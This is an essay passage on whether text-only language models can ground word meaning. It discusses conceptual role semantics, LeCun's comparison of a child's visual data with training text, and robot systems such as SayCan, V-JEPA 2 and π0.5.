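Conceptual role semantics is the idea that a word's meaning consists mostly of its relations to other words and thoughts. Pavlick points out that we readily understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037", although the phrase doesn't yet refer to anyone. Even the meaning of "raccoon" seems to depend little on appearance. In a study of children's concepts, changing an animal's observable properties never altered what the children thought made it a raccoon.

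Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view for language models in 2022. They argued that if meaning lies in how internal states relate to one another, we have to examine a model's internal states to tell whether it has meaning, because we can't tell from its training data or training objective. The decoding and editing experiments examine these states, but so far only in small domains such as colors, cities and board positions.

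A bolder reply to the octopus argument is that structure could also determine what words refer to. Programs can learn to translate between two languages without training on translated sentences, by aligning the word vectors of one language with those of the other. If text reflects the world closely enough, a similar method might match words to things.

In practice, the match between a language model's representations and perceptual ones is often coarse. Pavlick describes an experiment that used a linear map to connect a text-only language model to an image model trained without any words. The combined system captioned a tennis racket as a baseball bat, which is a related object but the wrong one. The symmetries of a calendar or a map also leave some matches undetermined. Irregularities in a large vocabulary settle many of these, but may not settle all of them.

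The philosophical difficulty would remain even if the match were perfect. Suppose a novelist draws a map of an invented town, and by coincidence it fits the streets of a real one. A visitor could use it to find the station, but the novelist didn't draw a map of that town. An ordinary map of Lisbon is a map of Lisbon partly because someone surveyed Lisbon to make it. A matching structure therefore makes it easy to connect words to things, but doesn't by itself connect them.

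Language models have a history of this kind. Pavlick gives the example of her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, whom almost no reader has met or seen in a photograph. Readers can still refer to her by name, because a chain of people connects them to someone who knew her. We rely on such chains to talk about most things, including distant countries and dead emperors. On this account, a similar chain connects a model to red things through what people wrote about them. Critics could reply that a person who learns a name intends to use it for the same woman as earlier speakers did, and that it is uncertain whether a model intends anything.

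In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a being doesn't need senses to think at all, because there could be a "pure thinker" with no capacity to sense. If so, the lack of senses doesn't prove that a language model lacks thought or understanding. His argument doesn't show that any existing model thinks, or that a pure thinker would know much about physical things such as tables and cats.

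Pavlick concludes that the debate is open and that evidence should decide it. The test would be to compare two models trained on identical language, one with grounding and one without. Pavlick's group tried this with text from cooking videos and found no measurable difference, but Pavlick does not count this as evidence because the group might have combined the images and text badly. In 2023 Pavlick thought a convincing version might be impossible with the available technology. By 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues had made such a comparison and found that images helped somewhat with spatial questions and hardly at all with physical commonsense. However, images are only one form of grounding, and the models did not touch or move anything.

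### Bytes seen and bytes read

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and is executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, makes a quantitative case for the senses. He compares the amount of text in a language model's training with the amount of data that reaches a young child through the eyes. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, slides for a lecture at Brown University, gives all the figures needed to check it. For the language model,

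$$3\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens}\times 3\ \text{bytes} = 0.9\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}.$$

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibers, each carrying about one byte per second:

$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\ \text{s}\times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{fibers}\times 1\ \text{byte/s} \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}.$$

LeCun's slide concludes that the child has seen more data than the model. The margin is now small, and it used to be enormous. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, used the same argument with different inputs:

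| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Bytes of text | 20 trillion | 90 trillion |
| Bytes per second per nerve fiber | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes seen by age four | 1,152 trillion | 115 trillion |
| Bytes seen for each byte of text | 58 | 1.3 |

Most of the change comes from the estimate for the nerve fibers. A 2024 forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, cited a rate for the optic nerves about ten times lower than LeCun's, and LeCun (2025) had adopted the lower rate by September 2025. With the 2026 figures, a text corpus of more than about 38 trillion tokens would contain more data than the child has seen. The full corpus for Olmo 3, a text-only model, has 9.3 trillion tokens, so the child has seen about four times as much data. Because the result depends on which corpus is used, the comparison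 can't show that text is insufficient.

Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. At LeCun's rates, a child who looks at a blank wall for one minute receives 120 million bytes, about as many as there are in 270 novels of 100,000 words. The sentence "The ice on the lake is too thin to walk on." has 43 bytes and could save the child's life. The optic nerves carry that many bytes in about 20 millionths of a second. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, though repetition can be useful, since seeing a cup from a hundred angles is a good way to learn its shape. Text is repetitive too. To compare the two sources, we would have to know how much a learner can extract from each, and byte counts don't measure that.

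Children born blind are a harder problem for the argument because they receive none of these 115 trillion bytes, yet they learn how objects behave and acquire much of what sighted people know about appearance. Their other senses help them, but they show that the volume of data received through the eyes does not account for the difference.

Lex Fridman put a version of the compression objection to LeCun in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). LeCun replied that language only approximates people's perceptions and mental models, and that much of our thinking has nothing to do with words, as when we imagine a water bottle turned by 90 degrees. This is a better argument than the byte count because it concerns what text leaves out. It also fits text-only models' low scores on mental rotation, though vision-trained models have trouble with that too. LeCun added that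 the grounding "doesn't need to be physical reality" and could be simulated. He therefore holds that an intelligent system must learn from an environment richer than text, but not that it needs a body like an animal's.

### Other people's experiments

LeCun also thinks a learner must be able to predict the results of its own actions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. Infants seem to build one by experiment. At about eight months, he says, a baby in a high chair will throw one toy after another on the floor and watch each one fall. A helium balloon fascinates the baby because it breaks the rule that objects fall.

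A learner that only observes may confuse causes with things that merely go together. Umbrellas and wet streets appear together, but opening an umbrella doesn't wet the street. Unlike a model in pretraining, a baby can rule out such mistakes by acting.

However, text records actions as well as passive observations. Recipes, repair manuals and laboratory reports describe what people did and what happened next. A model trained on them gets the results of a vast number of physical experiments, including some no infant could do, such as heating steel to 1,500 degrees. But the model doesn't choose the experiments. A baby can drop a toy whose behavior it can't predict, while the model is limited to the experiments people thought worth writing about, a selection affected by reporting bias.

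This disadvantage is smaller after pretraining. A text-only model that writes a program, runs it and processes the error message has acted in an environment made entirely of text and received the result. LeCun's standard allows for simulated environments, so this counts as experience, but a narrow kind that teaches the model about programs and very little about physical objects such as toys.

DeepSeek-V3.2, which is almost certainly text-only, was slightly better than people at working out from written descriptions how an observer or an object had moved. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that language systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". That claim is too strong for questions in text, but more plausible for physical action.

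### Robots

Animals have good control of their bodies and no written language, whereas AI has developed in almost the reverse order, with language ahead of physical control. In his 2024 slides, LeCun still listed mathematics among the things language models are not good for, but in his 2026 slides he asks why AI that can win at the International Mathematical Olympiad can't clear a dinner table. AI systems now prove major theorems without the dexterity of any animal, although these systems may not be text-only.

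LeCun also asks why machines can't learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. But a 17-year-old has already spent some 68,000 hours seeing and moving, if we apply LeCun's figure for small children of 4,000 waking hours a year. The example suggests that long experience of the physical world lets people learn a new physical skill with much less practice, but it doesn't show that people learn quickly from scratch.

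SayCan, a system that Google researchers described in 2022, is an example of what a text-only model can contribute to a robot. Each of the robot's skills had a short description, and PaLM, a text-only model, estimated how likely each description was as the next step in carrying out a person's request. A separate network used the robot's camera images to estimate how likely each skill was to succeed at that moment. The system multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product.

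Suppose that someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in sight. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Useful, according to the language model | Possible now, according to the camera | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Using the language model alone, the robot would have tried to pick up a sponge that wasn't there. Combining the two estimates makes it look for a sponge first.

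In a test with 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable series of steps 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. SayCan's language model, PaLM, had learned from text that a sponge is useful for cleaning up a spill and has to be found before it can be used. PaLM contributed nothing to the movements, which the robots learned from about 68,000 demonstrations in which people operated them by remote control.

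V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system from LeCun's former group at Meta, learned about the physical world without text. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the group first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot data. It learned from the video to predict how scenes change, and from the robot data how a robot arm's commands change them.

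To plan, such a system searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. If $s_0$ represents the present scene, $s_g$ the goal and $P$ the learned predictor, a plan of two actions minimizes

$$\big\|P(P(s_0,a_1),a_2)-s_g\big\|.$$

This calculation uses no words. With it, robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. This skill is modest compared with what a ten-year-old can do. But the training used less than one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video, so even here, most of the learning came from watching rather than moving. A learner may need much less bodily practice of its own if it has plenty of recordings of other bodies.

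More recent robots combine all three sources. π0.5, a model Physical Intelligence described in 2025, generates the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the arm's movements. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. But it was built from a vision-trained model, and its training included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, along with data from other robots and the web, so we can't tell from its success how much text alone contributed.

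Text is least useful for the parts of a skill that people perform without being able to describe. A reader can learn from a manual that a wet glass is slippery, but not how much to tighten their grip when it starts to slip. A robot has to get such details from cameras, touch sensors and practice, or from a simulation of them. Text-only models also match people's ratings less closely for movement than for most senses.

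However, a system seems able to learn these things in different orders. PaLM learned from text which steps a household task requires before anyone connected it to a robot, and it could use that knowledge as soon as the robot had the skills to carry out the steps.
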